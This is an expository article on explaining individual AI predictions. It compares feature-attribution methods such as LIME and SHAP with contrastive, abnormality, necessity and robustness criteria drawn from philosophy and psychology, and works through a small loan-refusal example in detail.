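# Contrastive, Abnormal-Condition, Necessity and Robustness Explanations of AI Predictions, Compared with Feature Attribution

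## Explaining a single prediction to a person

An explanation of an AI prediction tells a person why a model gave the output it did. One of the dominant forms is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. According to philosophers and psychologists who have studied how people explain events to each other, people instead usually answer a why-question with one or two causes. They may cite what separates this outcome from another, what was unusual, what the outcome depended on, or what would have produced it even under other conditions. Researchers have tried to build each of these ideas into explanations of models, and the resulting explanations do not always pick out the features with the highest attribution scores.

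### Classifiers, features and local explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into those it grants and those it refuses. The features are the facts about a case that the classifier takes as input, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of an image. The prediction is the category it assigns, which need not concern the future. Machine-learning researchers also call the label a classifier gives a photograph a prediction. Engineers usually use a training procedure to derive the rule for assigning categories from past cases, instead of writing it by hand, and the result may be too complicated for anyone to read. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes functions whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values.

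*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of lending. A decision function takes a person's features and returns a score, such as a probability of repayment, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The paper's imaginary applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her current account, and does not get the loan. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and that $14,000 would be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have given a different prediction. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, would instead give her one number each for her age, income and balance.

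Both answers are local explanations, which concern one prediction. A global explanation would describe how the model treats applicants in general. Both are also post hoc, or after the fact. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish post-hoc interpretation from transparency, which requires that a person can understand the model's inner workings. A post-hoc explanation can describe how the model behaved in a particular case without revealing those workings.

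It is easy to forget that the explanation covers only one case. The applicant in the example will probably assume that a balance above $14,000 would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. As Günther and colleagues point out, neither has to be true if the decision function is complicated. Such misreadings are common enough that researchers now study them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examined how lay people interpret explanations of individual decisions, and whether a conversational system could help them revise conclusions that the explanations didn't support. The study used a standard dataset on home-equity credit, recast as requests for a higher credit card limit because the participants knew little about home-equity loans.

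Explaining a prediction is also a narrower task than explaining the outcome it predicts. If a model refuses people who have missed a payment, the missed payment can be a cause of the refusal, but whether missed payments make people more likely to default is a question about borrowers. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes the features a model uses for its predictions from the features someone should change to affect the real outcome, and shows with five small causal models that rankings of the two can disagree. A bank could therefore explain its refusal correctly without telling the applicant what causes defaults.

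### Why people do not list every cause

The most influential work connecting explainable AI to the study of ordinary explanation is Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which covers more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. The survey focuses on "everyday" explanations, which tell someone why a particular thing happened, and discusses scientific explanations of general relationships only where they help with that.

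One of his examples is a story from Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), in which a Mr. Jones drives through a yellow light and dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the causal chain that the psychologist Denis Hilton later drew for it has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.

People explain a death by picking out a few of its many causes. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine that they belonged to the family of Mr. Jones, who had been killed when a teenager's truck hit his car, and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". In one version of the story, Mr. Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left a bit early. Participants were more likely to imagine changing the route in the first version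 and the departure time in the second. When asked to take the view of the teenager's family instead, they more often changed something the teenager had done. The causal chain was almost the same throughout, but the cause people picked depended on the details of the story and the point of view they took.

People select among causes partly because long causal chains are hard to take in, which is the reason Hilton gives. They also select for relevance. Miller quotes the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson on a death on the road, which the physician attributes to haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a faulty brake and the civic planner to tall shrubs at the turning. All four can be right, but each has a different question in mind, and an answer that suits the barrister would be of little use to the carriage-builder.

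Some evidence suggests that extra information does harm. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, which Miller also reports, participants predicted the grades of a student called David. Some learned only that he studied 3 hours a week, or 31 hours a week. Others also received irrelevant facts about him, and they made less extreme predictions, higher for the David who studied 3 hours and lower for the one who studied 31. The effect disappeared in a further study when the experimenters said that they had picked the facts at random. Apparently people assume that whoever offers a fact has a reason for offering it. Miller infers that the less relevant parts of a long causal chain will dilute the parts that answer the question. That seems plausible and would apply equally to a chart with 40 attribution scores, but the experiments tested how people predict grades, not how they respond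 to explanations.

Leaving things out also has drawbacks. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether what they stated was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes). People understood the recommender most accurately when explanations were both sound and complete, though these took more effort than people thought worthwhile. Sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. This does not directly contradict Miller, because their participants were learning about a system they would keep using, whereas a refused applicant has a question about one decision. The result suggests that how much to leave out depends on what the listener is trying to do.

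### Finding causes, selecting some, presenting them

Miller treats explaining as a cognitive process followed by a social one. The explainer first identifies the causes of an event and selects a subset of them, then conveys that subset to someone else. Miller also discusses a further step, in which the listener judges whether the explanation is any good.

*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) clearly distinguishes finding causes from selecting which one to cite. In its example, lightning strikes a dead tree and a forest burns. The lightning, the oxygen in the air and the dry leaves all influenced the fire, while the colour of the trees and the day of the week did not. Finding causes means separating the first group from the second. People then select from the first group when they call the lightning the cause of the fire and don't mention the oxygen.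 Quillien and Lucas point out that a rational agent could have a complete causal model of the forest without having a view on whether the lightning was "more of a cause" than the oxygen. If they are right, causal knowledge alone cannot determine which cause to cite, and an explainer needs a further rule.

John Stuart Mill thought that singling out one of an event's causes was essentially arbitrary. Germund Hesslow objected that people seem to choose in similar ways, which would be strange if the choice were arbitrary. Quillien and Lucas favour the idea that selection serves a practical purpose, since causes that carry over to other situations are the useful ones for making predictions or deciding where to intervene.

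How to present an explanation depends on the listener. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, treats an explanation as a turn in a conversation, subject to the usual constraints. A cooperative speaker keeps to the question and skips what the other person already knows. Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Participants had to explain the assault to a listener who already knew about George's character, or about the circumstances of the fight, or neither. According to Miller, they adapted their explanations to the listener, citing factors they thought the listener didn't know about.

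In real life the stages overlap, and people often have to work out what happened while deciding what to mention. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 215 participants, in which some of the facts were hidden and participants could sometimes infer them from the outcome. A classifier's prediction is simpler in one respect, because the inputs are on record and anyone with access to the model can change one and run it again. Miller even says that finding the causes is the easiest part of the problem in many cases. That is fair for a short rule, but harder to accept for large models, where attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction.

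Attribution scores belong mainly to the first stage. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature, and treats explanation as the broader category. A full set of scores covers every feature and leaves the reader to select among them. In practice, developers often show only the few features with the largest scores, which makes score size a selection rule. Miller found that AI researchers had mostly selected features by their importance to the decision, and knew of no study that had instead selected them the way people do. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly objected that relevance depends on the listener's interests and expectations as well as on statistical weight.

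Four of the criteria in Miller's survey are alternatives to size for choosing which causes to mention. An explainer can choose a cause that accounts for the difference between what happened and another outcome the listener has in mind (contrast), or one that is out of the ordinary (abnormality). The explainer can also choose a cause without which the outcome would have been different (necessity), or one that would still have led to the outcome if other conditions had changed somewhat (robustness). The survey also covers other criteria, such as whether a cause was intentional and how recent it was. These suit human actions better than columns in a table, although Miller suggests giving priority to features that record a deliberate act.

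Developers of AI systems still use these ideas. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) interprets "Why did the vehicle drive down road A?" as "Why did it drive down road A instead of taking a different route?" If the other route would have taken longer, the explanation is that road A saved time.

### The loan example

A small invented case makes it possible to compare these criteria with attribution scores exactly. A lender's model uses three yes-or-no features. It refuses a loan if the applicant's income is low and, in addition, the applicant has either missed a payment or never had a loan with this bank before. In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or, possibly both":

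refuse = L ∧ (M ∨ N)

The applicant has all three features, and the model refuses the loan.

| Feature | Meaning | This applicant | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Low income | Yes | 50% |
| M | A missed payment | Yes | 10% |
| N | No previous loan with the bank | Yes | 80% |

The missed payment can be to any company, so M and N do not exclude each other. The three features are independent in the population, so people with low incomes, for example, are no more likely than anyone else to have missed a payment. The features are not independent among real borrowers, but assuming they are keeps the arithmetic short.

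The formula is the whole model, with no hidden score behind it. Of the eight possible combinations of features, three lead to refusal: L with M, L with N, and L with both. M and N are interchangeable in the formula, although one is rare and the other is common. A loan officer with time for a single sentence could cite the low income, the missed payment or the lack of a previous loan, because each is true of this applicant and is a feature the model uses.

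The formula does not use the population shares, so they have no effect on the decision. They matter for explaining it because judging that something is unusual requires a population to compare the applicant with. Attribution scores also need a comparison. Sarpong and Commey note that every additive attribution method measures a prediction against some reference point, whether or not its users state it.

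## What a feature attribution score measures

An attribution score summarises how a model's output changes when an explainer removes a feature or replaces its value. Methods vary in what they put in the feature's place, which other features they change at the same time, and how they reduce the results to one number. Because of these choices, two sets of scores for the same prediction can differ and both be correct.

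### LIME: a linear fit near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the input being explained. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

LIME first divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of altered copies, deleting some words or greying out some patches, and records the model's prediction for each. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, so copies closer to the original count for more. LIME then fits a linear model, usually limited to a handful of parts, to the weighted predictions, and its coefficients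 are the scores. If a model diagnoses flu, for example, sneezing and a headache might get positive coefficients and the absence of fatigue a negative one. With more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately.

The loan applicant from the previous section has a low income (L), a missed payment (M) and no previous loan with the bank (N), and the model refuses whenever L holds together with M or N. Removing these three features in every combination gives only eight copies, so sampling is unnecessary. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, a weighted linear fit gives L a coefficient of 0.89, and M and N 0.22 each. If all eight copies count equally, the coefficients are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. If the weight falls off so steeply that only the nearest copies matter, L's coefficient approaches 1 and the other two approach 0, because income is the only feature that reverses the decision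 when changed alone.

So the scores depend on σ, and the loan rule does not determine the right σ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME, identified sources of uncertainty in the fitting procedure and warned against overlooking them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. First, the parts may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, no selection of patches can explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful to it.

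### SHAP: an average over every subset

LIME's coefficients also don't have to add up to the prediction. In the fit with halved weights, the linear model gives this applicant 1.04, but the lender's model gives exactly 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, fixed this with SHAP, which takes its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players when some players are useful only in combination. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

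The calculation requires a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are "known". The contribution of feature i to S is the amount by which the output changes when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This can depend on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged over all the orders in which the players could arrive. With n features, the score of feature i is

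φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency (or completeness): the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the value with no features known.
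- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that contributes nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in each.

Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different list of requirements. Their main addition was consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of features.

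Additivity is harder to justify than the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes two game theorists who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". It suits models that add up separate effects. In a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would expect. Additivity suits other models less well. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features which each average zero. The features always get equal scores, whatever their sizes. If there are two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets a score of 0.5.

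Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of all 2ⁿ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Fast exact algorithms exist for models built from decision trees. For other models, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which uses LIME's regression with different weights. They proved that these weights make the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. For three features, the weights force the fit to be exact when all or none of the features are present, and give the other six combinations equal weight.

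### The loan refusal, scored by hand

Computing v(S) for the refusal requires a rule for setting the features outside S. One option is to set them to "absent", which makes the baseline someone with a higher income, no missed payment and a previous loan with the bank. Another is to draw them at random from the population, so that v(S) is the refusal rate among people who share the applicant's features in S.

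| Known features | Output, others absent | Output, others drawn from the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.41 |
| L | 0 | 0.82 |
| M | 0 | 0.50 |
| N | 0 | 0.50 |
| L and M | 1 | 1 |
| L and N | 1 | 1 |
| M and N | 0 | 0.50 |
| L, M and N | 1 | 1 |

The 0.82 is the share of people who have missed a payment or are new to the bank (1 − 0.9 × 0.2). Half of them have low incomes, so the model refuses 41% of the population.

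With three features, the weight in the formula is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. With the all-absent baseline, low income contributes nothing when it arrives first and 1 in every other case:

φ(L) = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3

Adding the missed payment (M) changes the prediction only when low income is the one feature already present, so M gets 1/6. N is interchangeable with M, so it also gets 1/6. The scores sum to 1, which is the difference between the model's output for this applicant, who is refused, and its output for the baseline, which is accepted.

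With the population as baseline, the same weights give

φ(L) = 1/3 × 0.41 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.47

φ(M) = 1/3 × 0.09 + 1/6 × 0.18 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.06

and N again gets the same as M, although only 10% of people have missed a payment and 80% are new to the bank. These scores sum to 0.59, which is 1 minus the average refusal rate of 0.41. Low income now accounts for about 80% of the total, up from 67%, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

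### The baseline as an unstated comparison

Neither set of scores is wrong. The first divides up the difference between this applicant and someone with none of the three features, and the second divides up the difference between this applicant and the average person. Kumar and colleagues similarly interpret SHAP scores as answers to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the prediction and E(f(x)) is the average prediction.

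An average can be an odd comparison. Every applicant in the example gets either a 0 or a 1, so nobody gets the average outcome of 0.41, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone who understood the situation would expect it. Comparing the applicant with a particular person whom the lender accepted is more natural, but the scores then depend heavily on which person is used.

| Baseline | L | M | N | Sum |
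|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, no missed payment, previous loan | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| The population | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Higher income, no missed payment, new to the bank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low income, no missed payment, previous loan | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The refusal is attributed entirely to the applicant's low income when the comparison is with a new customer on a higher income, and not at all when it is with an existing customer who also has a low income. An applicant who asked why the bank had accepted a colleague on the same pay would want the last row, but a bank using SHAP with its usual settings would send the second row, probably without mentioning the population used for comparison.

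Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour, and a fault only when researchers omit the baseline from their report or present the scores as the single true answer. That seems right for researchers, but a refused applicant would need to know that a baseline exists and that another one would have produced different scores.

### Correlated features

After choosing a population, the explainer also has to decide how to draw the unknown features. A conditional value function draws them from people who match the applicant on the known features. An interventional one draws them independently of the known features. The two give the same results when features are independent, as in the loan example, and usually give different ones otherwise. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but Kernel SHAP assumes independence to simplify the calculation, which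 in effect makes it interventional.

Kumar and colleagues show how interventional and conditional calculations differ by adding a redundant feature. In the loan example, suppose the bank also records whether applicants receive a tax credit that goes to everyone with a low income and to nobody else. The model ignores this column. An interventional calculation gives the tax credit a score of zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. A conditional calculation gives the tax credit and low income equal scores, because learning whether someone receives the tax credit is as informative as learning whether their income is low. Adding the column therefore changes every existing score. Low income drops from 0.47 to about 0.23, the same score as the tax credit, and M and N each rise from 0.06 to about 0.07. The two identical columns together get 0.455, less than low income had on its own.

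The conditional score can be nonzero for a feature the model ignores, which is informative for some auditors who want to know whether a model is using a stand-in for a protected characteristic, as when lenders used neighbourhood as a proxy for race. The interventional score, however, requires running the model on people who cannot exist, such as someone with a high income who receives the low-income tax credit. A trained model has never seen such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

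Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. Sarpong and Commey describe one group that recommends interventional values for nearly all purposes, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation. Another group prefers conditional values in risk management, arguing that interventional values test the model where no data exist. The choice should probably depend on the purpose, since interventional values are needed to learn what the model computes and conditional values to learn what information reaches the decision.

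A third response is to use causal knowledge. One proposal counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give income all of the score it shares with the tax credit. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) infers the causal relations from data instead of asking an expert for them. The method draws the unknown features consistently with those relations, scales each score by the feature's estimated causal effect on the target, and rescales the results so that they still sum correctly. This avoids many impossible applicants. But a feature with no causal path to the target always gets zero, even if the model relies on it. That may suit a doctor looking for causes of a disease, but it would mislead an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses irrelevant information.

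### Different models, same scores

In the loan example, if the applicant clears up the missed payment, the model still refuses the loan because the applicant is new to the bank, even though M had a positive score. Changing N alone also fails, because the missed payment remains. Changing both works, and so does raising the income. The scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 don't show which of these changes would work.

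In fact, no amount of skill in reading these scores could reveal it, because a different rule produces exactly the same ones. Suppose a second lender refuses anyone who has a low income, and also anyone who has both missed a payment and never borrowed from it before:

refuse = L ∨ (M ∧ N)

With the all-absent baseline, this rule also gives L a score of 2/3 and M and N 1/6 each. But a higher income would get this applicant the loan only at the first lender, and a low income alone guarantees refusal only at the second. The scores therefore don't show what would flip the decision or what would guarantee it. The two rules do get different scores with the population as baseline, but an applicant who doesn't know the rules could not work out the rule from those scores either.

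Even the sign of a score can mislead someone about which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output is 0, so the feature's score is +2. An output of 2 is already the maximum, so any change to x would lower the output, but someone who wants a higher output might take the positive score as a reason to increase x.

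Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

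The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as income increases slightly, and sees only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising a falling one, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Then for any way of reading the scores,

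specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with 50% on both. A user who recognises falling models at least 90% of the time will be right about some rising model at most 10% of the time. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, including "income matters" and "income does not matter".

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to equal the prediction minus the model's average output over the baseline. Changing the model far from the input changes that average, and therefore the score, without changing how the model behaves near the input. One can therefore construct a model with any combination of local behaviour and score.

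This is a worst-case result, and SHAP might do better on real models, which are not designed to make it fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied less extreme cases. For one family of curves, too simple for the theorem to apply, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether scores predicted which direction of change would raise the output and whether a feature mattered locally at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and methods based on the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method beat guessing on images, though the tests concerned individual pixels and people usually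 look at whole regions. Scores for groups of features may be more promising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that even one group of correlated features can make ordinary scores fail on very simple functions, and gave a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of linear models, and gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes. The scores also remain a valid division of the gap between a prediction and its baseline. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues against using Shapley values even as measures of importance, because in some yes-or-no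 functions, features that appear in no minimal rule for the prediction score higher than features that do.

Most importantly, the theorem does not apply to someone who can run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. The test would raise no false alarms and detect over 90% of real effects. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. For the loan rule, eight runs would be enough to answer every question about what flips or guarantees the decision.

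### Debugging and auditing

Developers often use attribution for the less demanding purpose of checking whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the same pictures a second time may account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

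In another of their experiments, a classifier that sorted messages into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on held-out messages from the same collection, but only 57% on new web pages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. Another version, trained without many of these words, scored 89% on the original collection and 69% on the web pages. Accuracy on the original collection therefore favoured the worse version, but crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning usually identified the better one by comparing explanations. A cruder method, which deleted influential words until the prediction changed, also helped them, though less than LIME did.

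These tasks avoid most of the difficulties above. A developer who sees "Posting" near the top of a list doesn't need to know whether its score should be 0.2 or 0.3, and can test whether the classifier relies on the word by deleting it and running the classifier again. Attribution works well for ranking features to decide which to check first.

Auditors have also begun to compare scores across groups of people. A lender might accept men and women at equal rates while favouring women on one feature and penalising them on another, so that the effects cancel. In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) tries to detect this by training a second classifier to guess a person's group from the Shapley scores of the decision about them. If the classifier does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. This is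 a strict standard. In a linear model the scores depend on people's feature values, so a lender that uses income would fail if women and men in the data had different incomes. Ferrara intends to count such indirect dependence, but the scores cannot show whether it is unfair.

Recent surveys are cautious about attribution in general. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that explanations produced after the fact can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean identical rankings). They propose a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind a study's scores. Better reporting would help specialists compare results, but even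 experienced users misread the scores. In a study of data scientists that Kumar and colleagues describe, many participants misunderstood what SHAP's output represented and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

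## Contrast classes: explaining why this outcome rather than that one

An applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me but accept my colleague, who earns the same?" has chosen her own comparison, which an attribution method's baseline would otherwise set. Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the outcome the questioner compares it with the "foil". Many hold that why-questions usually have the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the foil Q is unstated, and that the foil determines which of P's many causes belong in the answer.

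### Fact, foil and contrast class

Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the same words can express several questions. Someone who asks why a conductor in a power station is warped may want to know why this conductor warped and another one did not, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind the contrast class. It includes the fact (his word is "topic") and all the foils. Eve's offer of an apple explains why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but to explain why he ate it rather than refusing it, we would have to describe his motives.

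A why-question can have more than one good answer even when its contrast class is fixed. "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" can be answered by saying that the heart pumps it or that it carries oxygen to the tissues, whichever foil is chosen. Van Fraassen therefore adds a relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants. He also says that such a question presupposes that the fact is true, that everything else in the contrast class is false, and that at least one reason of the right kind is true. If someone asks why Peter rather than Paul has a disease, and both have it, the second presupposition is false and the questioner needs to be corrected.

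Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the fact over its alternatives, which it can do even while making the fact less likely. In his schematic example, the fact is one of ten outcomes that each begin with a probability of 0.099, while hundreds of others are very unlikely. The answer lowers the fact's probability to 0.090 but reduces that of the other nine almost to zero. It favours the fact because the fact now stands out from its alternatives.

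Germund Hesslow, in papers from 1983 and 1988, made the comparison part of the thing explained. For him, someone who asks why a barn burned down is asking about a difference between that barn and other barns. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, sets out Hesslow's definition using an object a, a property E, and a reference class R of objects to compare with a. A cause C adequately explains why a has E if

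- every object in R would also have had E if C had been true of it, and
- a would not have had E if C had not been true of a.

A dropped cigarette meets both conditions. Other barns would have burned if someone had dropped a cigarette in their hay, and this barn would not have burned without the cigarette. Oxygen fails the first condition, because the other barns contain oxygen and did not burn.

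### Lipton's Difference Condition

Miller and several other AI researchers have built on Peter Lipton's version, from 1990. Under his Difference Condition, an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning something that helped to cause P and has no counterpart among the events that actually happened where Q did not occur. The idea resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't.

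In *Making a Difference*, Lipton tests the idea on Smith, who has paresis, and Jones, who does not. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill, which counts against the view that an explanation must show that the outcome was likely. Smith's syphilis would not explain the contrast if Jones had syphilis too, although it would be just as much a cause of Smith's illness.

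The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a similar condition, that an explanation should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had occurred. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. His wish to be among friends doesn't explain the choice, since he had friends in both places. Lipton objects that Lewis's condition is too easy to meet. If both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still meet the condition, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. The Difference Condition gives the right result because it compares what actually happened on each side.

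Lipton admits that his condition is too simple as it stands. It is hard to say in general which absence corresponds to a given cause. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he preferred Monash to Oxford. Sometimes there is no second case to compare, as when warming explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. That explanation involves no other thermometer.

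Two real cases also tend to differ in several ways. Suppose the loan applicant, who has a low income, a missed payment and no previous loan from the bank, compares herself with a colleague whom the bank accepted. The colleague has also missed a payment, but has a higher income and has borrowed from the bank before. Only the difference in income matters, because the model would accept anyone with the colleague's income. Lipton leaves open whether to require that the missing event would have helped to bring about the same outcome in the other case. Hesslow's first condition already requires something like this, and it correctly excludes the lack of a previous loan.

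Hesslow's second condition is a problem when the applicant is compared with a different colleague, who has the same low income but has had a previous loan and has not missed a payment. The applicant's missed payment and lack of a previous loan together explain the difference, but neither meets the condition alone, since changing only one would not reverse the refusal.

The lack of a previous loan is one of countless absences, or things the applicant has not done. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, argue that contrast picks out the absences worth citing, and that a small amendment to Lipton's condition is enough to do this. The missing loan is worth citing because the colleague did have one.

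### Objections and replies

It is unclear whether every why-question has a foil. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that one can always supply "not P", so that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" becomes "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than not eating it?" A single theory then covers all why-questions, but the contrast rules out few causes, since anything without which Adam would not have eaten the apple is relevant again. Lipton claims only that many why-questions are contrastive. He finds "Why E rather than not-E?" awkward because it requires working backwards from a different outcome to a different past. If Johnson had not won the race, he might have trained less, slept badly, or tripped. A specific foil, such as Christie winning, leaves fewer possibilities open.

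Contrastive explanation is harder when the outcome depends on chance. Wesley Salmon thought one could explain even a very improbable outcome, such as drawing a green ball from an urn, by describing the random process that produced it. But the same description would fit a red ball equally well, so it can't explain why the ball was green rather than red. Salmon therefore concluded that not all explanations are contrastive. Chatbots raise the same difficulty because they usually choose each word partly at random. If two words were equally probable, the best explanation of why the chatbot wrote one rather than the other may be that it happened to be drawn.

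Another objection is that contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", and John Carroll later defended a similar view. Lipton gave the counterexample that his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but may not explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out. Carroll replied that the preference explains both.

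Gijsbers makes Carroll's reply hard to accept by imagining someone who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. This preference still explains the person's choice between the two plays, but it would be a bizarre reason for being at the theatre. The phrase "rather than *Candide*" lets the explainer assume that the person would choose one of the two plays. Temple's side could add this assumption to the question. But once we assume that either P or Q happened, whatever explains P also explains why Q did not occur, so there is only one thing left to explain. Gijsbers considers this decisive, and it does seem to be for alternatives that exclude each other.

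Lipton also thinks contrastive questions can be harder to answer than plain ones. Kate's good essay does not explain why she rather than Frank won a prize, because Frank's may have been good too. Gijsbers accepts this, but points out that if Frank's essay was good, the quality of Kate's does not explain why she won either.

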